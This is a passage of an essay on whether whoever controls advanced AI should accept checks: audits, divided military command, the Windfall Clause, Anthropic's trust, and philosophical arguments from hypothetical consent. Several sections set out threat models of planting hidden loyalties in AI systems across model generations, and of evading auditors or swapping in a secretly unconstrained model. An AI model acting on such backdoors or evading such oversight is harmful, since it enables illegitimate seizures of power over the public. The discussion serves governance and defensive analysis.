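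In this example, merging the developers lowers the total by about two points, with or without checks. Adding checks lowers it by more than five points, whether there is one developer or several. The number of developers and the limits on them are separate choices, so an argument for having fewer developers doesn't justify leaving them unchecked. Forethought similarly thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

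The ranking would change if the unchecked project's risk of abuse were below 6.25%, because the project would then be safer than several checked developers. At 10%, it could not be safer than them however well it prevented catastrophes, because abuse alone would bring its total risk to 10%.

The checked project is better than several checked developers only if its risk of abuse stays below about 5.3%. If this risk is 3% while the checks hold and 10% if the project escapes them, several developers become the better choice when the chance of escape is more than about one in three. For people who would accept a merger only if it has checks, the choice can therefore depend on how reliable those checks are.

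Suppose the example also includes a worse rival, whose victory would carry a 30% total risk and who can win only if checks slow the single project down. The project should still accept checks unless they give the rival more than a 26% chance of winning. Checks that also bound the rival would not give it this advantage.

The totals so far count abuse as being as bad as catastrophe, which Hobbes would have disputed. If abuse is only half as bad, one unchecked project has the same expected harm as an 8.8% chance of catastrophe, which is lower than the 10% for several checked developers. But adding checks to the project lowers its figure to 6.4%. An unchecked project is the best of the four options only if abuse is less than about 15% as bad as catastrophe. To defend unlimited control with these numbers, a follower of Hobbes would have to think permanent rule by an abusive controller is that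 mild by comparison.

### Rules that people may regret

Someone can agree that the controller will need limits and still think it is too early to choose them. In its March 2026 paper on early agreements, Forethought distinguishes regret about how a decision turned out from regret about the reasoning behind it. A homeowner who insures against lightning and never suffers a strike may wish they had kept the money, but buying the policy was still sensible. A teenager who signs away years of future earnings may later realise the decision was foolish even given what they could have known at the time. Societies restrict what children can sign mainly to guard against this kind of bad reasoning.

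Someone who gains control of advanced AI may resent a limit only because it now binds them, which is no objection to the rule. But people might also discover that they misunderstood what they were regulating. For example, suppose they limit how many chips anyone can put in one datacentre, and developers then learn to train dangerous systems across thousands of small sites. The limit would no longer protect anybody, but it could still delay harmless research.

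Forethought gives Russia's privatisation in the 1990s as an example of what can go wrong. The government gave every citizen an equal voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling through hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

Uncertainty leads to fair rules only if the people choosing them are about equally ignorant. The vouchers gave everyone an equal start, but only some people understood what they were worth. Similarly, executives and officials know much more than the public about what advanced AI could do. They might offer people cash to give up a right to block certain uses of AI, before most people understand how much that right will matter.

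Forethought suggests guardrails for early deals about future resources. One is to let people sign only after they pass a test of understanding, although people would disagree about the pass mark, as they do about consent to euthanasia. Another is to cap what anyone can commit, perhaps at 10% of their eventual claim, to limit the damage from the worst mistakes. Courts could also void a deal if somebody had seriously misjudged it given what was knowable at the time. Courts already release people from contracts signed under duress, but not for poor judgement alone.

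Voiding would have to work differently for checks on a controller. In a private deal, it protects people who were too confused or desperate to bargain well. But the controller would have the strongest motive to ask for a check to be voided, and could argue, perhaps correctly, that nobody understood the technology when the rule was written. The power to void a check should therefore belong to the people the check protects, or to judges whom the controller can't appoint. A cap is easier to adapt, since an agreement could cover a few especially dangerous uses of AI and leave everything else for later.

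An agreement can also have a time limit. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would prove. Forethought thinks this may be what made the treaty possible. But if one side has become much stronger by the time the limit expires, the new terms will favor that side. Both sides also know the date in advance, so they may race to improve their bargaining positions and abandon the deal early.

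A review date is safer than an expiry date if the talks fail, because the old rule stays in force and the people it protects can refuse a bad offer without losing that protection. With an expiry date, the strongest party can wait until there is no rule at all.

### Acting now or waiting

Waiting also has a downside, because the gain from an agreement tends to shrink as one contender pulls ahead. Suppose that a good rule is worth 100 and having no rule is worth 0. A rule written today has a 30% chance of being a mistake, which means a loss of 50 if the rule is permanent and 5 if people can correct it later. Suppose also that people who wait will certainly write a good rule if the contenders can still agree to one.

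| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Permanent rule now | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50 = 55 |
| Revisable rule now | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 5 = 68.5 |
| Wait | 100 × the chance that agreement is still possible |

Waiting is better than a revisable rule only if the chance of a later agreement is above 68.5%. This calculation favors waiting by assuming that people will make no mistakes once they know more and that nobody will abuse their power in the meantime.

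The revisable rule loses its advantage if the winner can use the revision procedure to remove it. A 19% chance of the winner removing a good rule this way would make the revisable rule worth no more than the permanent one. People who want flexibility because they are unsure about the future should therefore make sure the controller can't revise the rules alone.

Rules also differ in how many decisions they leave for later. A ban on training AI to permanently obey one person takes an option away from the controller but leaves most other decisions open. An agreement that permanently fixes how to divide the wealth from AI, or which moral code all AI systems must follow, takes options away from everybody. Ignorance is a good reason to postpone decisions about wealth and moral codes but a poor reason to postpone the ban, because without it a controller might make those decisions alone, and nobody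 else could reverse them.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests how a whole AI project could keep later choices open. The first project to build AGI might become, in effect, a world government. This makes it more desirable for a coalition of democratic governments to run the project, because the other members could resist one that turned authoritarian. The coalition would start with an interim arrangement and a binding commitment to renegotiate after a set number of years, as the satellite organisation Intelsat did. People could then design permanent institutions after more thought and with help from better AI. Forethought holds these views only weakly. The commitment to renegotiate would also not be enough by itself. Shared control would have to continue if the talks failed, or the strongest member could gain by making them fail.

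Even an interim arrangement has to settle some things early. If each country's votes depended on its population, a country could seize power by creating enormous numbers of digital citizens. Forethought therefore proposes fixed voting weights that roughly reflect each country's size at the start. But the weights could become very unfair as populations change, and correcting them might require the consent of the countries that benefit from them.

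## Which checks the argument supports, and whether they would outlast a winner

People who agree that a controller of advanced AI needs limits may still disagree about which ones. The argument from shared ignorance supports only checks that people could accept without knowing whether they would hold power or live under it. This rules out both a law written to hold back one company and a promise that the winner can cancel.

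### Four tests

A check that the argument supports should pass four tests:

1. It names no person or firm, and applies to whoever gains control.
2. It is tolerable both to the eventual controller and to the people under them.
3. Its cost is small compared with the harm it prevents.
4. The controller cannot repeal it alone.

A check cannot name anyone, because the contenders agree to it behind a veil of uncertainty, without knowing who will win. It has to be tolerable both to the winner and to those under the winner's control, because each contender could end up in either position. It must also burden the winner only slightly. This matters most to front-runners, who may accept such a check even when they would refuse to share the prize equally.

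The repeal test is whether the check will still exist when people need it. A check that might fail can still be worth having. If it makes people 5 units worse off and would prevent a loss of 60, it is worthwhile as long as it has more than one chance in twelve of holding. The more a check burdens people, the more reliable it has to be to justify that burden. The test includes the word "alone" because any rule may turn out to be a mistake and need changing, so it is enough that a change requires the agreement of somebody independent.

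### Rules for AI, audits and divided authority

The most direct check is to train AI systems to refuse to help anyone, including the people who run them, seize power. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups recommends that developers write such rules into the documents that describe how their models should behave, and into contracts with governments. The rules would also cover research, so that an AI system helping to build its successor would refuse to give the successor a hidden loyalty.

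These rules barely restrict a well-meaning controller, because few legitimate tasks involve overthrowing a government. The details are harder to get right. In one of Forethought's scenarios, engineers want an AI system to follow ethical limits as well as the law, but management persuades the company that this would harm productivity. The system then carries out legal orders that could prepare a coup. In another, military robots must obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody has clearly settled which comes first when they conflict.

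The larger weakness is that whoever trains the AI can retrain it. A chief executive could leave the published rules in place and have a private copy made without them. The rules pass the test on repeal only if something else stops the executive from doing this, such as security that prevents even senior staff from accessing unrestricted versions.

Independent auditors might find the private copy or a hidden loyalty. To get hidden loyalties into an army's systems, a plotter may have to pass them through several generations of AI, and auditors could examine each generation. If each audit has a 30% chance of catching a hidden loyalty, and the audits are independent, the loyalty has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of getting through five of them. If all five use the same flawed method, that chance could stay close to 70%. Several groups of auditors with different methods are therefore more useful than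 one group that returns every year.

Audits can apply to every developer alike and need not cost much. However, Forethought warns that hidden loyalties could be very difficult to detect, especially if a developer has much more advanced technology than its overseers. Audits may therefore work well only while developers have similar capabilities. They also make a difference only if someone outside the controller's power can act on the findings.

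Dividing authority makes it harder for one person to give the order. Forethought proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armed forces should buy AI for their systems from several suppliers. If three suppliers each provide a third of the force, a hidden loyalty in one supplier's systems affects only that third. But Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other units from intervening. Dividing the force therefore achieves little unless the other two thirds can resist quickly.

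Divided authority is harder to repeal than the other two, because each person with a share of it can refuse to give it up. Its main drawback is delay, which a controller could tolerate for a short list of the most dangerous uses, such as changing whose orders military systems obey, but probably not for everything AI does.

### Wider access

Forethought's report names exclusive access to the best AI as one of three dangers and recommends that developers share their capabilities with several independent stakeholders. A legislature with systems as good as the president's could then check the president's claims.

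A system that helps a legislature find weaknesses in its computers can also help a criminal exploit them. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced a model, Mythos Preview, and at first let only selected organisations use it for cybersecurity work. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026) reports that the company restricted access because of the model's capabilities. The restriction may well have been sensible, but it also meant that one company chose who could use a powerful tool.

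The form of access determines how dangerous it is and how long it lasts. A company that offers its model over the internet can cut off a customer at once, but it cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded, so publishing a model is the hardest check here to repeal. Publication also gives the model to people who would do harm with it, and it doesn't guarantee access to the next one. Contracts that give courts, legislatures and auditors access to each new model, and that the company cannot end by itself, would be less dangerous and still provide some protection.

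### Sharing the profits

The most detailed proposal for sharing the gains from advanced AI is *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), under which AI firms would sign binding contracts to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous. A short paper with the same title, by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), called this an "ex ante commitment".

The obligation works like income tax, but with brackets set as shares of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In the 2020 report's example, a firm owes nothing on annual profit up to 0.1% of gross world product. It owes 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1% of gross world product, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above 10%.

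| Annual profit as a share of world output | Amount owed as a share of world output | Share of the firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06% (Apple in 2018) | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.009% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 0.209% | 10.5% |
| 10% | 1.809% | 18.1% |
| 20% | 6.809% | 34.0% |

At the time, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything on this scale. The small payments required below 1% of world output are meant to get a firm used to paying before the sums become large, and to give a court evidence that the firm meant to be bound.

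A firm might sign early because the promise costs little at that stage. In the report's example, a firm in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. If that happened, it would owe about $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10% a year and weighted by the 1% chance of owing anything, the promise costs about $650 million, roughly one and a half times what the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. As soon as it signs, the firm could gain goodwill and find it easier to recruit researchers, and governments might be less inclined to seize its assets.

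By the same method, a firm with a 50% chance of reaching those profits in five years would face an expected cost of about $1.4 trillion, roughly 2,200 times as much. O'Keefe and colleagues called the project time-sensitive because firms would become less willing to sign as the profits began to look more likely.

The legal case for the clause also depends on judging it *ex ante*. Company directors in Delaware, where many large American corporations are incorporated, must act in the corporation's interests. But courts generally look at whether a decision was reasonable when the directors made it. The report compares the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was valued at about $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion. Granting them was probably reasonable, even though paying him that much in 2005 would have been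 absurd.

A legal critique written a few years later, *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, doubted that English courts would make a firm pay if it broke the contract. Courts do not award compensation for losses they consider remote speculation, and a claim that one company is about to earn more than 1% of world output might sound like speculation until it happens. Courts also won't order a firm to keep a promise it got nothing for, or to break a contract with a third party who acted in good faith. A firm might therefore sell a nearly finished system to an outsider who had never signed. In response to a similar worry, O'Keefe and colleagues had said that the sale price would itself count as profit, but this protects the public only if the firm sells the system for close to its full value.

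These doubts give the firm a reason to break its promise. Suppose the firm is about to owe $100 billion, and losing in court would cost it that amount plus $1 billion in legal fees. Breaking the contract is then cheaper unless the firm's chance of losing is above 99%. The critique suggests letting a panel of experts set the damages, or having firms promise a unique class of shares instead of money, since English courts are more willing to order someone to hand over something unique. Its author, then a law student, did not consider any of these ideas foolproof.

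Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, asked whether firms would want to leave the clause after learning who was ahead. In their model of a race, each firm can go faster by taking less care. If the leader takes more care than its lead allows, its rival will overtake it. Sharing the prize makes the loser better off, so the firms compete less fiercely and the leader can take more care.

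In the paper's standard case, with two firms, the chance of disaster is about 23% without a clause and zero if both firms pledge the whole prize. Firms that do not yet know who is ahead gain from this pledge if they value a dollar given to good causes at about 58 cents or more. The paper also finds that firms have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous.

Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would rarely want to back out, but their formulas are less reassuring about a firm with a long lead. Such a firm can be fully careful without the clause, so the clause only costs it money. In the standard case, if both firms have pledged the whole prize to causes that they value at 60 cents on the dollar, the leader would prefer to have no clause in about 72% of races. The paper bases its conclusion on a leader often being willing to sign some new clause, usually a weaker one. That does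 not mean the leader would want to stay in a strong clause that it signed before it knew it was ahead.

The Windfall Clause therefore passes the tests on naming and tolerability, and costs firms little when they sign it, but it is weak on repeal. It also limits only how much of its profits a controller keeps, so a firm could pay everything it owed and still use its AI to take over a country.

### What the leading companies have in place

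Anthropic created a check on itself before it was clear how powerful it would become. The lawyers who helped design the trust explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that it gradually gives a group of experts the power to elect a majority of the company's board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that the arrangement keeps the five trustees from having any financial interest in the company.

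In October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the trust's power over the board has no expiry date. A separate share, held by a company that seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else shareholders decide. Any four of the seven can direct that vote (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no four agree, the share's votes split the same way as the public's.

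The trust does much better than the founders' vote on the test against naming anyone. The trust limits whoever runs Anthropic, and its trustees can change. The founders' vote belongs to particular people, whom the filing describes as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The argument from ignorance does not support their vote, even though that description may be a good reason to trust them and the vote may protect the company's mission from investors who care only about profit. People who did not know who they would be could not agree to it on those grounds.

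The founders' vote does at least end. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if the number of founders remaining in the company that holds the share stays below three for 90 days, a further 450-day transition begins, after which the share disappears. The board will then divide into three groups that face election in different years. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that companies once used this structure to resist hostile takeovers.

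It is harder to tell how well the trust would withstand the people it is supposed to check. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, so it would have to rely on the directors it has chosen. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the 2026 filing, pointed to a provision that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If a similar provision still applies and the founders' share counts towards that majority, using it would require votes from both the founders and other stockholders.

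Outsiders would find it very difficult to enforce the trust's terms. Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that outside shareholders can do so only if they hold at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year and keep it until the lawsuit ends. For a company that could be worth $1.5 trillion, that probably means owning about $100 billion of stock. The trustees, the company and the founders' entity can each enforce the agreement themselves, so in practice the check depends mainly on insiders.

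Anthropic also divides some authority over its models. Its chief executive and a designated safety officer normally decide whether the company has assessed a model's risks well enough to go ahead. But the board and the trust must both approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies are creating similar dangers anyway. The extra approval guards against the excuse that companies are most tempted to make in a race. Sharma asks who ensures the approvals happen, and whether a company can afford to wait for them. He suggests that boards work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch, because nobody will use a power to pause if using it would bankrupt the company.

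OpenAI's history shows that a board's formal power to dismiss a chief executive may not be enough to remove him. In November 2023 its board used that power to dismiss Sam Altman. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that he was back within five days, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's own staff, many of whom had shares at risk. Three of the directors who had dismissed him were still on the board when he returned, and two of them then resigned. Altman had no right to overrule the board, but he prevailed because the company could not function without the people who took his side.

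Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. This was a weaker check than it looks, because almost everyone on the foundation's board at the time of the restructuring also sat on the company's, and people rarely restrain themselves as firmly as they restrain others.

Both companies also publish rules for their models. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, instructs them to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI's Model Spec rules out using its models for mass surveillance or to erode people's participation in civic life. Rules like these apply no matter who runs the company and place little burden on an honest controller. But each company can rewrite its own rules, and outsiders can't tell from either document what a privately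 trained model would do.

A company may also try to limit what a government does with its AI. According to Financial Express, the US administration moved to restrict Anthropic's government business after the company opposed mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A court ruled largely in Anthropic's favour in August 2026, but in September an appeals court upheld a separate decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. The government could not simply remove the company's limits, but it could punish the company for insisting on them and buy from another supplier. The limits would be much harder to avoid if every supplier had to include them.

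### Public rules and new proposals

Laws do better on this point because a company cannot repeal them. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The rules apply to any company that offers such a model there. But the Act exempts military, defence and national security uses, so it would not restrain a government that became the controller. It also depends on companies wanting European customers, and a company with a decisive advantage might not need them.

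In September 2026, leading American developers agreed at the White House to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories. The terms are the same for everyone who signed and place little burden on them, but the agreement is voluntary and any company can withdraw. It also covers only the companies, although the government that arranged it is another contender for control of advanced AI.

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with his company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that developers could easily game this measure and that it misses much of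 what makes a model capable.

Such limits on capability would treat all developers alike and could slow the arrival of a decisive advantage. But they would restrict the AI much more than the person who controls it. If every company stopped at the same capability level, one of them could still give a single person command of a million copies of its AI. Limits on capability therefore need to be paired with limits on control, and the exchange between the companies was mostly about capability.

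### Why a winner would break the deal

A contender agrees to limits because it might lose, and that reason disappears once it has won. Forethought's paper on early agreements accepts that a power confident of taking almost everything would have a strong selfish reason to break its promise, and that sanctions or a damaged reputation would not deter it. The paper discusses four ways two great powers could still hold each other to a deal, all of which could also apply to a check on the winner.

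The powers could grow gradually, keep a rough balance, and retaliate against any small violation. This works only if each can see what the others have, no single violation can be decisive, and all care enough about the future. The American and Soviet treaties on nuclear weapons relied on satellites and inspections to meet the first condition. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences, so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other and had less to gain from cheating.

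An invented example shows how a deal can fail when a single violation can win permanent control. Two powers each get 1 unit a year from keeping a deal. A power that cheats gets 3 units in the first year, but only 0.2 a year after the other retaliates. It will keep the deal if it values next year's benefits at least 71% as much as this year's. Now suppose that cheating lets it disarm its rival and take 2 units every year for good. The more it values future benefits, the more it then gains by cheating. Forethought worries that one side could develop the technology for such a move in secret.

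Staged renegotiation lowers the stakes of each agreement. A first deal might cover only resources that will be useful within 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate the rest later. Like any time limit, this gives both sides a reason to race as the date approaches. A deal could instead come up for review when AI reaches a set capability level, but developers would then have a reason to hide how capable their systems were.

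The powers might also bind themselves by each handing part of its decision-making to AI systems that enforce the agreement, even against the government that built them. Such a system might retaliate automatically if the other side cheats, or damage its own side's assets if its own side cheats. Forethought compares the idea to "Dead Hand", a mechanism for automatic nuclear retaliation, although an AI system could match its response to the size of the violation. But neither side can easily confirm what the other's system would do. A ruler could show inspectors a system that enforces the agreement and keep another ready to disable it.

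Joint enforcement would have countries share this power. The United States and China could build an impartial military force together, run by AI systems bound to uphold the agreement and strong enough to defeat either country. In the past, whoever captured such a force could have ruled the world. Forethought suggests that AI systems designed by both sides might in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify. That is hard to reconcile with its own report on coups, in which it expects hidden loyalties to be very difficult to find, and there would be a very strong incentive to hide one in a jointly built army. The paper also mentions a milder approach, in which the two countries merge some of their functions, as European countries merged their trade policies, until separating would hurt both. That works while each side still needs what the other contributes, and advanced AI could reduce that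 need.

Forethought is fairly unsure whether any such deal would be possible, but more hopeful than not, partly because the powers could combine several of these methods. Combining them helps less than it seems to, because they all work less well if a power can hide what it is building. Four methods that each had an independent, even chance of failing would all fail only about 6% of the time, but a single secret breakthrough could defeat these four together. Reliable inspection would therefore help a deal more than another method of enforcement.

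### Courts as insurance

Politicians have long faced a milder form of this problem. A party that helps write a constitution may lose the next election, and a strong court would protect it if it did. The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg developed this insurance theory in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003). When South Korean politicians agreed on a new constitution in 1987, no party could be sure of winning, and they created a strong constitutional court that ordinary citizens could bring cases to. In Mongolia, where the former communist party still dominated, the 1992 constitution let parliament reject the constitutional court's initial rulings.

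In *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?* (2014), Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg examined 204 countries from 1781 to 2011. They found that electoral competition within a country helped explain why it gave courts the power to strike down laws, and found no evidence for explanations based on federalism or the spread of international norms. This supports the prediction that self-interested people accept limits when they might lose, although the study cannot show what the politicians were thinking.

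The evidence on whether such limits last is more mixed. Matthew Stephenson (2003) argued in *When the Devil Turns* that governments keep respecting independent courts only if elections stay competitive, the parties are patient and averse to risk, and the judges are fairly moderate. Maria Popova (2012), in *Politicized Justice in Emerging Democracies*, compared Russia with Ukraine and found that stronger political competition could make courts less independent. Ukrainian politicians who feared losing power had more to gain from favourable verdicts, so they put more pressure on judges. Similarly, a close AI race might persuade contenders to accept an auditor but also give them a reason to corrupt it.

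A check can fail once one side can change it without anyone else's consent, as happened in Hungary. Its constitutional court was among the most powerful in Europe and had passed the test on repeal for twenty years. Then in 2010 the party Fidesz and its ally won more than two thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to amend the constitution without the opposition. They soon restricted the court's power to review laws on budgets and taxes, and then added new judges.

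Even Hungary held further elections, but a controller with a lasting decisive advantage would not have to face one. The history of courts is therefore better evidence that contenders will accept limits than that a permanent winner will obey them. This favours checks that take effect while several contenders are still strong enough to defend them, such as divided command over military AI. Once one contender has won, there might be nobody able to enforce a court ruling against it.

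## Whether an agreement nobody made can justify a limit

A controller strong enough to ignore a check may still be wrong to do so. This depends on step 4 of the argument, that a rule everyone would accept under fair ignorance is justified to everyone. Nobody has made such an agreement about AI, so the controller could object that they never agreed to the rule and that what they would have agreed to is irrelevant.

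### The missing contract

In the eighteenth century, many British writers held that governments draw their authority from an original contract with the people. Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, looked for such contracts and found that nearly every government on record had begun with conquest or usurpation. Even in the Revolution of 1688, which supporters of the theory liked to cite, a majority of seven hundred people decided for nearly ten million.

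Some philosophers replied that people consent silently by staying in a country. Hume compared this to saying that a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep accepts the captain's authority because he doesn't jump into the sea. Continuing to live in a society that runs on one company's AI shows about as little consent to that company's power.

Hume also thought a contract would add little even if somebody found one. If people should obey their government because they promised to, they still need a reason to keep their promises. That reason is that society could not function otherwise, which already explains why they should obey. By the same reasoning, someone who wants checks on AI can point to the harm those checks prevent without appealing to a contract.

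The review article *Constitutional Political Economy* (1988) quotes Brennan and Buchanan as calling the record of how states began essentially irrelevant to their argument, which concerns agreements that people could make. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin attacked the use of such hypothetical agreements in *The Original Position* (1973). A real contract binds even a party who misjudged their own interests when signing it, but he wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

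His best-known example is about a painting, and the prices here are added. On Monday, the owner thinks there is a 1% chance that the painting is worth $5,000, and that otherwise it is worth $20. Its expected value is about $70, so she would sell it for $100, but nobody makes an offer. On Tuesday, she learns that it is worth $5,000. It would be unfair for a court to make her sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that she would have agreed on Monday. A company that has just won the AI race can make the same objection to limits it would have accepted when its prospects were poor.

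Dworkin contrasts this with a poker game in which the players discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One player refuses to throw in the hand because he is about to win. The others tell him he would have agreed to throw it in if they had discussed it beforehand. Dworkin thinks this points out that the solution is so obviously fair that only somebody about to win could object. The real argument is that the solution is fair, and the imagined agreement adds nothing to it.

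At least for limits on power, the winner of the AI race is more like the poker player than the owner of the painting. The owner's good luck hurts nobody, and forcing her to sell would only move $4,900 from her to the buyer. An unchecked controller's good luck puts everyone else at the controller's mercy, which was already a reason for limits before anybody imagined a contract. A demand for half of the winner's profits is more like the painting case, so it depends more on whether the winner really promised to pay.

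Nobody yet knows who will control advanced AI, so the contenders can still sign an agreement before they know who will win, and those who sign will have made a real contract. But a signature is poor evidence that the terms are fair if the signer had to accept whatever the others demanded. Dworkin makes a similar point about a player so eager to join a game that he would have accepted any rule the others insisted on.

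### Reasons people already have

Rawls expected people to ask why they should care about an agreement that never took place. In a passage that Dworkin quotes, he answers that people do in fact accept the conditions of the original position, or could come to accept them on reflection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he meant the original position as an account of the moral point of view on questions of justice. For example, someone may already believe that being ahead in AI does not entitle a company to rules written in its favour. Imagining a company that doesn't know it is ahead helps that person see what their belief implies.

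Dworkin doubts that ignorance of one's position only removes unfair demands. People can reject an obviously unfair rule, such as one that exempts a named company from every limit, without imagining any ignorance. When the rules are not obviously unfair, ignorance changes which one is in a person's interest. Someone who does not know their position might cautiously require nine approvals out of ten, while a front-runner who knows its chances prefers seven. Neither number is plainly unjust, so the front-runner can ask why it should accept what it would have chosen if it knew less. Rawls's reply therefore supports having some check better than it supports a particular level of strictness.

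Dworkin accepts that imagined consent matters in some cases, such as when a doctor wonders whether an unconscious patient would want a blood transfusion. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) tries to explain why by comparing two unconscious patients who would both refuse the transfusion if they were awake. One is a Christian Scientist who would refuse because of a faith central to her life. The other is afraid of needles and would like to be rid of the fear. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the second patient. He is unsure whether the doctor may treat the first, but certain that doing so is more troubling.

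Enoch concludes that consent protects two things: nonalienation, which is living in line with one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty, which is having the last word on matters that are one's own to decide. Imagined consent can sometimes replace real consent for nonalienation, but never for sovereignty. If Enoch asks for the salt at dinner and his daughter withholds it for the sake of his health, she can't justify this by saying that he would agree with her under better conditions, because he has already made a decision that was his to make.

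Enoch also answers the objection that the underlying reasons provide all the justification and the hypothetical agreement adds nothing. A patient might have agreed to a transfusion because she feared death, loved her family or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor needs to know only that she would have agreed, not why. This answer is weaker if the test is whether she would have agreed had she been rational, since that is already a question about her reasons. The case for checks on AI usually relies on this rational test, because it concerns what contenders have reason to accept.

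Enoch thinks people care a great deal about sovereignty in politics, and he calls attempts to base political authority on hypothetical consent hopeless. A dictatorship whose policies match everybody's deepest commitments is still a dictatorship if the governed have no say. A controller of AI therefore can't justify ruling people by claiming they would have agreed to it.

If the controller also invokes sovereignty against the checks, the claim is weak, because how an army of AI systems treats other people is not the controller's own business in the way that Enoch's salt is Enoch's. The claim is stronger when a check reaches into a company's private affairs. An auditor who looks for hidden loyalties in a model has a better reason to intrude than one who reads all the staff's email.

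### Who decides what people could have agreed to

Buchanan used possible agreement to test existing rules. In J. Charles King's account (*Contract, Utility, and the Evaluation of Institutions*, 1988), each person asks whether the constitution they live under could have come from a real contract they took part in. If it could, they should regard it as legitimate even when it sometimes works against them. M. Scott King's *Rules for Non-Radicals* explains that Buchanan needs unanimity, at least in principle, because he recognises no outside standard for calling a rule good.

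The economist Leland Yeager complained that writers in this tradition protect their claims by adding the word "conceptually". If they say only that people could conceptually agree to a rule, nobody can refute them by finding people who refuse. Charles King thinks this is unfair to Buchanan, who is open about reasoning hypothetically, but King raises a related objection. People really are uncertain about the future, but a veil that makes them forget what they already know is something an analyst chooses to add. Buchanan once wrote that people could agree to some transfers of money behind a "sufficiently thick" veil, but an analyst who thickens the veil until everyone agrees has assumed the conclusion.

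The earlier example of a society with 100 positions shows how easily this can happen. With checks, everyone gets 60. Without them, the controller gets 100, and everyone else gets 80 or 0, with equal probability. In the table, one company is really ahead, and only what the analyst lets it know changes.

| What the company knows about itself | Its chance of control | Expected value without checks | Does it accept checks? |
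|---|---|---|---|
| It is the front-runner | 50% | 70 | No |
| It is one of four contenders | 25% | 55 | Yes |
| It holds one of the 100 positions | 1% | 40.6 | Yes |

An analyst who reports that the leading company "would agree" to a limit is assuming that the company doesn't know it is ahead. There may be good moral reasons for this assumption, but the analyst needs to argue for them, as Rawls tried to. Real uncertainty about who will end up in control doesn't support the assumption, because a company can be uncertain about that and still know it is ahead.

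Buchanan's usual approach avoids the problem by starting from what people have and know today, and letting those who gain from a rule compensate those who lose. Scott King points out that this can mean paying people for things they had no right to. If landowners seized their estates by force, a reformer who needs their agreement still has to buy them out. A company that took the lead by stealing a rival's model could demand payment for accepting an audit. Scott King also sees a danger in giving up on unanimity, because people who are sure they know the right rules may force them on everyone else.

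Asking whether people could agree to a rule is more useful for rejecting rules than for choosing among them. This test rules out a law aimed at one named company, but many different systems of audits and approvals would pass it.

### Prospects or outcomes

Even if imagined agreement counts for something, a person hurt by the rules may ask whether to judge the rules by that person's prospects when people chose them, which may have been good, or by how things turned out. Contractualists, who hold that an action is right if nobody could reasonably reject the principle behind it, disagree about this. T. M. Scanlon, the best-known defender of contractualism, compares people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up, so sparing any number of people a headache could never justify letting one person die.

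In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends ex ante contractualism, which judges complaints by people's prospects. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) sets out Frick's main example before criticising it. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 will probably die.

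Someone who judges by outcomes chooses the vaccine that paralyses one leg, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child who can't use a leg. Frick chooses the risky vaccine. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the risky vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child. Each child's guardian, caring only about that child, would therefore pick it. Whatever happens, whoever chose it can tell every family that it was the best choice for their child given what anyone knew.

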